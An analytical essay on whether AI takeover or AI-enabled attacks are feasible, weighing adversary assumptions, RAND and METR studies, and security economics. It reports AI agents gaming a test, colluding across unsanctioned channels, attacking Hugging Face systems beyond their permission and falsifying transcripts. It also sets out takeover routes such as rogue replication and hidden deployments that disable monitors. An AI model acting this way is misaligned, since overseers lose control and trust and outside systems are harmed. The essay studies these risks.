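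Progress might be slower than METR's trend suggests for several reasons. Testers have few very long tasks and few people who have completed them, so the top of the scale is uncertain. Longer tasks also need more computing, and AISI estimates that work that would take a person a week uses billions of tokens. An intrusion may depend on judgement as well as programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Most test tasks also don't include defenders who change their systems and respond to intruders, as real defenders do.

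Progress could also be faster, especially if AI speeds up AI research. And an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a 50% chance on each attempt. If the odds of success fall in proportion to the length of the task, a model with a time horizon of 27 hours would have about a 12% chance at a 200-hour task. Ten independent attempts would give a 72% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would often fail for the same reason, so the true figure would probably be lower, but an attacker with enough money for ten attempts might succeed before October.

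## Do the arguments that AI could not take over survive a persistent opponent?

In a takeover the attacker is the AI, so an adversary model has to include how many copies are running, how long they have, whether they need to hide and how much help they get from people. The word "takeover" also refers to different outcomes in different arguments that a takeover is infeasible. An AI could escape its developer's control without gaining power over anyone else, and it could gain power over a country, or over everyone, without killing them. An argument that one of these outcomes is nearly impossible may not apply to the others.

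### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Michael Vermeer and two colleagues examined how an AI could kill every human. They tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat by looking for such a scenario. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether an AI could succeed and set aside whether it would try.

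RAND researchers examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because some people would survive even if every warhead exploded. They couldn't determine whether disease was a likely route, but didn't rule it out. The climate scenario came closest to refuting their hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their report as calling it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they were unsure what an AI would contribute to it. Vermeer concluded overall that extinction would be "immensely challenging" to bring about but not impossible.

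The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without people to maintain it. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The opponent in this study is strong in some respects. It is determined to kill everyone, and Vermeer's account mentions neither a deadline nor how many copies of the AI there are. But each of the three scenarios gives the AI one weapon. The team acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several methods, which would raise the risk.

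Extinction is also an unusually high threshold for a successful attack. By Vermeer's figures, a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An attack that killed all but 800,000 people would therefore count as a failure in this study.

The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that an AI could take control first and decide what to do with people later. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or roughly one in 7,800.

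The distinction between control and extinction is right, but Rotterdam is a poor guide to the effort control would take. Germany had already invaded and could have bombed other cities, so the Dutch surrendered to much more than one air raid. An AI would need a comparable means of force, or people willing to use force on its behalf. Commenters on the article also complained that it gave no concrete example of a strategy RAND had missed.

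### Slow experiments, nanomachines and power

A common reason for doubting a sudden takeover is that physical processes take time. An AI may think much faster than a person, but cells still take days to grow and factories take years to build. Suppose people need ten years to develop a new machine, with nine spent on thinking and meetings and one spent waiting on experiments. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need one year, or nine years if the experiments took nine of the ten.

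This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could invent and build a new weapon over a weekend, but it is a much weaker argument against an AI that can wait nine years or one that needs only existing machines. Several laboratories could also run experiments at the same time if none depended on another's result. People might do the hands-on work for pay without knowing whom they worked for, and robots may eventually replace them. A RAND paper on robotics raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", although it predicts that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings.

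Doubts about exotic technology apply only to accounts of a takeover that depend on it. Some rely on nanomachines, tiny devices that the AI would design and have somebody build from individual molecules. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed how far this research had got, what was holding it back and how much machine learning might speed it up, and doubted that an AI could invent such machines in a short time. The argument assumes that the AI has to act quickly. An AI that had decades, and thousands of engineers who thought they were working on something harmless, would not be limited by time, though the physics might still stop it.

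Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* that intelligence alone doesn't give anyone power. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. In their view, human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence, so people who control the tools could stay in charge of systems that are better than they are at many tasks. The essay lists many ways to do this, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) highlights its prediction that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

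An AI with no money, no staff and no access to anything important can't do much, however clever it is, but this argument assumes that people keep those things from it. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that people will hand them over willingly. In its example, two investment firms have equally good AI systems. One firm checks every recommendation before acting, while the other follows its AI's recommendations without checking and makes many more trades. If the AI systems are better than human traders, the careless firm earns far more.

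The example works only if the AI is reliable and regulators don't step in, and a firm that never checked its trades could go bankrupt over one bad mistake. Still, a company that sees its rivals getting rich this way will find it hard to hold back. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI resembles earlier technologies because its effects are gradual. People can become dependent on AI gradually too, so slow change wouldn't by itself keep them in control.

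Some people might also give an AI power because they want to use it against others. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people who find a rogue AI implausible wrongly dismiss the wider danger that very capable AI would make dangerous technologies easier to create. An AI that works for a government already has an army on its side, so the gap between intelligence and power would do little to protect that government's enemies.

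The simplest argument is that people could switch the AI off. This is true of a program that runs on one computer, if the owner notices the trouble, knows which machine to unplug and wants to unplug it.

The table lists the opponent each argument seems to assume. Most of these assumptions are implied, because people who make the arguments rarely state them.

| Argument | Number of AIs | Time | Secrecy | Help from people |
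|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone is too hard | Not stated | No deadline | The AI must hide its plan for long enough to succeed | The AI needs help at first, then has to manage without people |
| The physical world is slow | One, or a few with limited laboratory space | Days to months | The AI must hide the work | Little |
| Nanomachines may not work | One | Short | The AI hides until the machines exist | Little, from people who don't know the purpose |
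| Intelligence isn't power | Any number, each under human control | Years of gradual change | People can monitor what the AI does | People don't hand over control |
| People could switch it off | One, in a known place | Long enough for people to notice and agree | The AI doesn't hide or copy itself | Nobody protects it |

An AI that could copy itself, wait for years and pay people to help would fall outside most of these rows.

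### One route or every route

Most of these arguments rule out one route to takeover, and critics reply that others remain open. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, describes a takeover using nanotechnology but presents it as a lower bound on what an AI could devise. He reasons that if a human can think of one workable plan, a much more capable AI will find one at least as good. Refuting the nanotechnology plan therefore doesn't rule out a takeover by other means.

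titotal accepts this. When a critic called the nanotechnology article beside the point, titotal replied in the discussion below it that it investigated one proposed method and was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole. But the article wasn't beside the point. Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology because detailed published analysis seemed to show that it was physically possible, so doubts about it weaken the lower bound. If a hiker claims that there is at least one way up a mountain and points to a path that ends at a cliff, there may well be another path, but the hiker hasn't shown it.

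Critics can also argue that we can expect an AI to win without knowing how it would do so, just as a beginner can be almost certain of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. This inference is sound in chess because grandmasters have beaten beginners countless times from equal positions. AI has no similar record against humanity, and the two sides may not start equal. A grandmaster with only a king left can't checkmate anyone. People start with the power stations, factories and armies, and nobody knows how much more capable an AI would have to be to overcome that advantage.

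Sceptics answer that nobody can test a claim about a route nobody can describe. They are right that such a claim can't settle the argument, since it would sound just as convincing if it were false. But in machine learning and cryptography, attackers have repeatedly found methods that defenders never considered, so even a long list of refuted routes can't show that a takeover is impossible.

A sceptic can make a stronger argument by finding something that every route to takeover requires, because ruling out routes one at a time may miss some. RAND attempts this with its four requirements. Testers can check some of them without knowing the AI's plan, for instance by measuring how well a model deceives people. But it is hard to show that each requirement is necessary. An AI that wanted power could do without two of the four, because it wouldn't need to aim to kill everyone and could keep people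 alive to maintain its machines.

Protecting the likely targets would also block many routes to takeover at once. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about defending critical infrastructure against a future superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). If such defences worked, they would also protect against a person who ordered an AI to attack. But they would have to withstand the opponent's best attempt, so they can't be tested properly until something close to that opponent exists.

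Sceptics also argue that a takeover takes many steps, all of which have to succeed. If there are ten steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole plan has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). This is a good objection to any single detailed story, but it is weaker against an opponent who can change the plan. If the AI has two independent ways to complete each step, both with an 80% chance, each step has a 96% chance and the whole plan about 66%. The steps' chances may also be linked, since an AI that is good enough to complete the first five is more likely than most to complete the other five.

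It also matters whether the AI can retry a step. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people will have to make a very powerful AI safe on the "first critical try", without the unlimited retries that science usually allows. Sceptics point out that the AI may get only one try as well, because a failed takeover would alert people, who could then tighten security and shut down similar systems. This helps the defender only if somebody notices the failure. Both arguments could be right about different AIs. A weak one that attacked too early would give people a warning, while a strong one might succeed before they had any warning.

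### Could people switch it off?

In November 2024, METR published an analysis by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of "rogue replication", a scenario in which AI agents copy themselves onto computers outside their developer's control, earn money to pay for more computing and hide from the authorities. The three found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale once agents were capable enough, but they were reasoning about future systems and hadn't seen one do it. Surviving this way would also fall far short of taking over. A thousand hidden copies that spent all their income on computing would be a serious problem for the police, but they would need far more to threaten a government.

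Companies already run their models in several data centres at once. Vox reported that stopping a rogue AI that had copied itself might require shutting down large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined this and two other drastic responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and none looked reliable.

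One option was to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, but covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Another option was to shut down the internet. This would be hard because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, so traffic can often take another route. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. The last option was to release specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. These tools are still speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

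This is strong evidence against the claim that people could always switch an AI off. But Vermeer assumed that the AI had already spread around the world, or was about to, and deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. The AI in the paper can also survive without human maintainers, which is one of the capabilities that made extinction look so difficult in RAND's earlier study. The paper therefore gives little reason to think people would fail to stop an AI they caught while it was still in one company's data centres.

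Officials might not work out in time who or what was attacking them. RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That pessimism partly reflects the scenario, in which the agents had already spread widely, but officials could have trouble identifying the attacker even on the first day.

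People may also be unwilling to switch off an AI they depend on. MIRI recalls that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the whole country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary dimming of lights for one minute. People would surely accept more disruption to save their lives than to honour an inventor, but they would first have to agree that their lives were in danger. And if a hospital used the AI to treat patients, switching it off could kill some of them.

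The best public evidence about an early switch-off comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and explained how they monitored those models. METR wanted to know whether the models could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

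METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one. But according to its *Progress Report* (2026), they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. They were good at engineering but much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue model disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. An actual model would have found this much harder, because the monitors could also have read its planning. METR thinks that monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

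This conclusion is unusually useful because it specifies how hard the company has to try. It doesn't cover a rogue deployment that nobody is looking for. METR also expected the conclusion to go out of date, because it thought more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. Any of the four companies could have silently withdrawn partway through, so the exercise was a weaker check than a mandatory inspection.

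### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

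Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to cheat. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, they found within four hours a general way to produce the right answers. But they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI hadn't included.

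The agents made the kind of foolish mistake that sceptics often predict AI systems will make. The mistake made the incident worse, because agents that understood the test could have cheated without attacking anybody. A flawed opponent is less likely to complete a long plan, but it may do damage that a more competent one would have avoided.

The incident is strong evidence against the assumption that a single AI would work alone. OpenAI had started the agents separately, but they formed teams, gave each other assignments and shared what they learned. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR identified 533 agents that had been using the main message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

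Some agents also ran experiments that risked their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn from the result. When one of these agents failed, hundreds of others could use the information, so failure set the group back much less than it would a burglar, who has to stop once caught. An adversary model for AI agents should therefore treat the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the feedback between attempts as closely connected.

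The incident does not show that all AI systems would cooperate. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the message board. Some sceptics expect rival AI systems to keep one another in check. The incident is little evidence about whether systems from different companies, with different goals, would work together, because these agents came from one developer and many had the same goal.

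The case does show that isolation needs testing like any other defence. OpenAI has said that agents in training had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, about two months before the attack. But one set of supposedly isolated computers is a poor test of isolation in general. A commenter on an article by one of the investigators asked why OpenAI hadn't used machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. That would have been stricter, though it would have limited what the agents could do in the test.

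The incident fell far short of a takeover. The table compares it with the four things RAND's team thought an AI would need to cause extinction.

| Requirement | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | The agents were trying to pass a test |
| Control of key physical systems | They reached some of Hugging Face's computer systems, with no reported control of weapons, factories or power supplies |
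| Survival without people | They depended on computers that people owned and maintained |
| Persuading people and avoiding detection | They mainly tried to fool an automated scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained small falsifications |

Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the agents reached five customer datasets and one database, among other systems, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its released software. The attack also faded within days. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended at once, so this isn't clear evidence that people could have stopped the agents at will.

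The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They concentrated on July 7 to 13. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that, but those compromises were outside the scope of the investigation.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She is judging how quickly the agents' behaviour has changed, not estimating the probability of a takeover.

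In Cotra's scenario, agents first set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company and weaken the systems that might detect it. They bring newer models into the group and gradually gain control of the company as it hands over more of its work. They can seize military power only once governments and armed forces depend on the company's systems. The agents in July weren't trying to do this, and Cotra thinks they made little effort to hide.

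The many-steps objection applies to this scenario, but it is weaker than it would be for a list of unrelated steps, because agents that had disabled the monitoring could fail repeatedly at the later steps without anyone noticing. That makes the first step the most important one to watch. In late August 2026, Cotra predicted that leading agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden deployment within six months. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of AI companies in late 2026, which would be an early test of that prediction.

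## Why do many feasible attacks never happen?

Most arguments that an attack is infeasible fail against an opponent with many copies, years to spend and little fear of failure. The best objection is that such opponents are rare. Most people who could do serious harm never try, and many of those who do try want something, usually money, that they can get more easily another way. Anyone who plans for a tireless attacker everywhere will spend a lot of effort on attacks that never happen.

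This objection is more about whether an attack is attractive or likely than whether it is feasible. Stealing a grand piano from a fourth-floor flat is feasible, since removal firms regularly take pianos out of flats. But it is unattractive to a burglar, who could steal a laptop in a minute. Any particular piano is also unlikely to be stolen this year, partly because few people are burglars.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs | What could make it false |
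|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is infeasible | An attacker with stated resources would fail | Serious attempts by people with those resources, or a lower limit on the cost | A better method, or more resources |
| The attack is unattractive | An attacker who could succeed would rather do something else | The attacker's aims, costs, gains and alternatives | A lower cost, a bigger gain, or an attacker with other aims |
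| The attack is unlikely | Nobody, or almost nobody, will succeed in a stated period | The number of people who want to do it, and records of past attempts | More attackers, or a change in what they can do or want |

People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. Thirty years without an attack may be a reason to think one is unlikely next year, but if nobody tried, that record is almost no evidence of whether a serious attempt would work.

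### Criminals who need to make a profit

Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most internet users can't have a persistent attacker of their own. With two billion users and even two million attackers, users would outnumber attackers by 1,000 to one. The internet therefore doesn't fit the traditional model used by security engineers, in which one attacker faces one defender who has to block every possible attack. If every user did face such an attacker, it would be hard to explain why careless people aren't hacked every day.

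A criminal who wants money needs the average gain to exceed the average cost:

E{G} − C > 0.

E{G} is the average gain across all attacks, including the failures. C is the cost of an attack, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. An attack that works very well on a few people can still have an average gain below its cost.

Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their banking password, and a criminal's software can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on about one person in a million. At a cent per person, the criminal spends about $10,000 for each account they get into. Those accounts have terrible passwords, but the criminal still loses money if they hold less than $10,000 on average, because the criminal also has to pay for trying everyone else.

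Herley distinguishes attacks that take barely more effort as the number of victims grows from attacks that take effort for each victim. Sending twice as many spam emails takes little extra effort, while researching twice as many victims takes about twice the effort. Most types of attack need effort for each victim, so criminals who use them must choose their victims well. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts, they must find signs that are 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. For comparison, by the figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even after decades of research.

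Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief who gets into an account also needs a "money mule", someone who passes the money on in a way that nobody can reverse. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Large attacks may also earn little, as with a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

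This is a convincing account of ordinary online crime. But Herley deliberately leaves out attackers who want something other than money, such as spies and vandals, who may achieve their goal as soon as they get in.

### Predicted attacks that didn't come

Security researchers warned for nearly a decade that people would attack industrial control systems connected to the internet. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, tracked more than 10,000 such devices. The predicted attacks had not yet happened, although the number of vulnerable devices kept growing.

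Adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool machine-learning models, beat most defences, but their record is harder to explain if we assume a determined attacker. The best-known early paper on them has more than 18,000 citations, yet in early 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a malicious person using the mathematically optimised kind to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

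Terrorists have mostly chosen simple weapons, such as guns, bombs, knives and vehicles. Breivik wrote about biological weapons but killed people with a bomb and guns. Simple weapons are easier to get and more likely to work, so an attacker who mainly wants to kill has good reason to prefer them. Aum Shinrikyo was an exception. It kept trying to make biological weapons after repeated failures, when a group that cared only about results per dollar would probably have stopped.

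Some evidence points to the same pattern with AI. According to netwars' *The Sutton effect*, Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas studied the early effect of AI coding tools on the cybercrime business and found little change so far. The article adds that criminals will adopt whatever works, so this finding may not last.

### Most software flaws go unused

The best data on how often attackers use an opportunity comes from software flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. That was equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws recorded in those months, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The news site Clubic reported that by mid-November the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, while the exploited share stayed near 1.4%.

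Attackers do not seem especially drawn to flaws found with AI. Of the 1,061 such flaws that Garrity could identify, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%.

Attacks often don't follow even when a method has been published. The security company VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for more than 10,000 of the flaws recorded in 2025, but attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws by the end of December. Part of the gap arose because much of the AI-generated exploit code was fake or didn't work.

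These percentages are less reassuring than they look. Garrity's 1.4% compares the number of newly exploited flaws with the number of flaws recorded in the same period. Many of the exploited flaws were recorded earlier, so 1.4% isn't the share of 2026's flaws that attackers will eventually use. The number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, and the share fell only because the number of recorded flaws rose by 45%. The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

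The figures count a flaw once whether attackers use it against one company or a million, and they omit it if nobody notices the attacks. They are good evidence that attackers ignore most flaws, but not that the ignored flaws would be hard to exploit, and someone trying to get into one particular company may need only one flaw.

### Warnings that no evidence can refute

Sceptics also have a fair complaint that many security warnings can never turn out to be wrong, as Herley (2016) concludes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but no observation can prove the opposite. If someone warns that an attacker will guess a six-character password, but not by when, the warning could still come true however many years pass without a break-in. Herley had used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without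 incident.

A warning that an attack "can" happen, rather than that it "will", can't be disproved, because nobody can observe that something is impossible. Adding "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't fix this, because after every failed attack the person giving the warning can say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

One result is that precautions accumulate, because people add them in response to new kinds of attack but accept no evidence as a reason to remove them. Herley cites a calculation that a person with a different random password of moderate strength for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 places of pi. AI developers could face a similar problem if critics can always demand another safeguard and no test result could show that an old one is useless.

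A single successful attack is enough to refute a claim that the attack is infeasible. A prediction that an attack will happen is harder to refute, because the person who made it can always say that it needs more time.

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make an observable difference. Claims about attackers can be made testable in the same way. No test could show that "This network is insecure" is false, but several teams could test the claim that two professionals with $10,000 and six weeks would probably get in. The claim looks wrong if every team fails. If most of them succeed, it is the claim that such attackers wouldn't get in that looks wrong.

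This works less well for rare or terrible harms. Herley points out that if an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to observe millions of users for several years to see whether a precaution helped. Someone making a claim about a biological attack can still specify the attacker, but researchers can responsibly test only parts of the claim.

### The marginal-risk framework

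The idea that critics should compare AI with what attackers already have became prominent in the debate over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for measuring marginal risk and includes the use of open models to find software flaws automatically as an example.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and what resources they have. In the example, the attackers range from individual hackers to groups sponsored by states.
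2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws. They also need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies use several layers of protection, search their own software for flaws and pay outsiders who report them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this work with open models.
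5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.** Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The example assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them. It also assumes that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

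Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. But when they applied the same framework to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. There were already victims, and users could adapt open models to depict a particular person, run them on a laptop and share the adapted version with people who had no technical skill.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They said these six were not enough on their own to show that open models increased the risk, though that didn't make them wrong.

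The first step requires much of an adversary model, which makes this framework more useful than simply stating that the information is already on the internet. The fourth step is easier to misuse, because a lack of evidence means little if a technology is new or nobody has looked hard. Kapoor and colleagues themselves cited the small RAND and OpenAI planning studies for the finding that language models did not significantly increase access to information for biological attacks, but neither study could have ruled out a modest benefit.

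The sixth step has held up best, because readers can check its assumptions against later events. Anthropic helped keep the first assumption true in 2026 by giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. An open-weight model with the same abilities would make that assumption false, because attackers and defenders would get it on the same day.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the framework can't be used to weigh a model's risks against its benefits and doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out AI takeover.

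Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast AI transforms society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. They take AI's potential seriously and call for a broad set of defences. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these.

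Attackers face human limits too. A criminal gang has to learn new tools, recruit money mules and agree on how to split the profits. But a gang of five can change its methods in a week, while a hospital may need months to replace an old computer system. Human limits could therefore slow defenders more than attackers, at least for a while.

### AI propaganda

People often argue about whether AI propaganda would work rather than whether anyone could produce it. By 2023, few people doubted that a language model could write a convincing false story. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that this would make little difference. They said there was already more misinformation online than people wanted to read, so making it easier to produce would not attract more readers. They also doubted that more polished falsehoods, or messages tailored to each reader, would change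 many minds.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) have since tested some of this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The conversations did shift opinions. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person mattered much less, as Simon and colleagues had expected. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

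The claim that AI can't persuade people is no longer reasonable. But the study participants had already agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, whereas a propagandist first has to find an audience.

Two campaigns show how much this can matter. According to the news site The Record, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation that both combined ChatGPT with older methods. The Russian group set up a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently didn't know who they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of its claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian group used seven fake journalists to get nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but its AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

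Both groups had the same tool, so the Russian group's greater reach may have come from its staff and its respectable-looking institution, though two cases aren't enough to be sure. OpenAI could also describe only the campaigns it had caught, and an official denial shows that a claim spread but doesn't show that people believed it. Still, it is too broad to say that AI propaganda doesn't work. A lone person posting AI-written comments will probably achieve very little, but a government that can pay for an office and staff may do better.

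### Cheaper attacks and unusual attackers

The economic argument depends on costs, and AI can reduce them. Suppose a fraud takes $20 worth of a person's time for each target, succeeds 1% of the time and brings in $1,000 when it works. It brings in an average of $10 per target, so the criminal loses an average of $10 on each attempt and gives up. If an AI system can do the same work equally well for $1, each attempt makes an average profit of $9, even though the targets are no more careless than before.

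Herley says cost is the main limit on attackers' effort, so this reply follows from his own argument. Costs may fall a lot, judging by how cheaply GPT-6.2 Astra got through the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range. AI could also help criminals choose victims by reading public information about far more people than a human could. Other costs may hardly change. For example, a thief who uses AI to steal a thousand passwords still needs people to move the money.

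Falling costs matter most for attacks that require separate effort for each victim, which Herley saw as the best candidates for defenders to ignore. Advice based on the old costs could leave people unprepared for the attacks that AI makes profitable.

Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe may not care about profit. Such a person doesn't need a method that is repeatable or works on average, and evidence about ordinary criminals is a poor guide to what they will do. The historical record doesn't rule them out either. By the rule of three, thirty years without a mass-casualty biological attack is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of almost 10% a year, even assuming the chance stayed constant. Capable AI was available in few of those years, so the record is little evidence about attackers who have it.

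For spam or petty fraud, it makes sense to plan for the typical attacker, because the harm is the sum of many small losses. Nuclear regulators instead plan for a "design basis threat", a well-trained group that most plants will never meet. The typical person is an even worse guide if a technology gives many more people the means to cause a disaster. Suppose 1,000 people have the means, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying and succeeding. The chance of a disaster is then about 0.1% a year. If a million people have the means and are no more malicious, it is about 63%. Whether AI could enlarge the group that much is a question of feasibility, which can't be settled by pointing out that nearly everyone in it has good intentions.

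## What should a claim of infeasibility say about the attacker?

Whether AI could enable many more people to cause a disaster depends on what those people could do with a given amount of time, money and help. Anyone who claims that they would fail should therefore state how much of each the claim assumes. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several ways to specify these amounts, nearly all designed for misuse of AI by people rather than takeover by AI.

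### Six attributes of an attacker

The most detailed proposal is by Zhang, who also surveyed how company policies describe attackers. It describes an attacker by six attributes and divides each into four or five tiers. Zhang wrote it as a master's project at Tsinghua University in 2026, so it is a starting point rather than an established standard.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Middle tiers | Highest tier |
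|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Types prompts into an existing product | Runs a model independently; builds tools around it; alters its parameters | Does things with AI that the field had not thought possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Can follow a procedure; can plan an approach; can do the work and fix problems alone | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people who do every job | Up to 12 people; up to 30; up to 100 | More than 100, with knowledge that outlasts its members |
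| Operational infrastructure | What anyone can buy or download | Access to an institution's facilities; facilities of their own | Large facilities that can run for years |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Up to a week; up to a month; up to six months | Over six months |

To build a profile, the analyst picks one tier from each row, or a range of tiers where unsure. Picking a single tier from every row allows 12,500 combinations (5⁵ × 4). Unlike the points for attack potential, the tiers don't add up to a score.

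Separate rows are useful because real attackers are often strong in one respect and weak in another. RAND's operational capacity levels increase people, time and money together, so one person with $500 and a whole year doesn't clearly fit any of them. Zhang's scheme puts this person in the bottom tier for money and organisation and the top tier for time.

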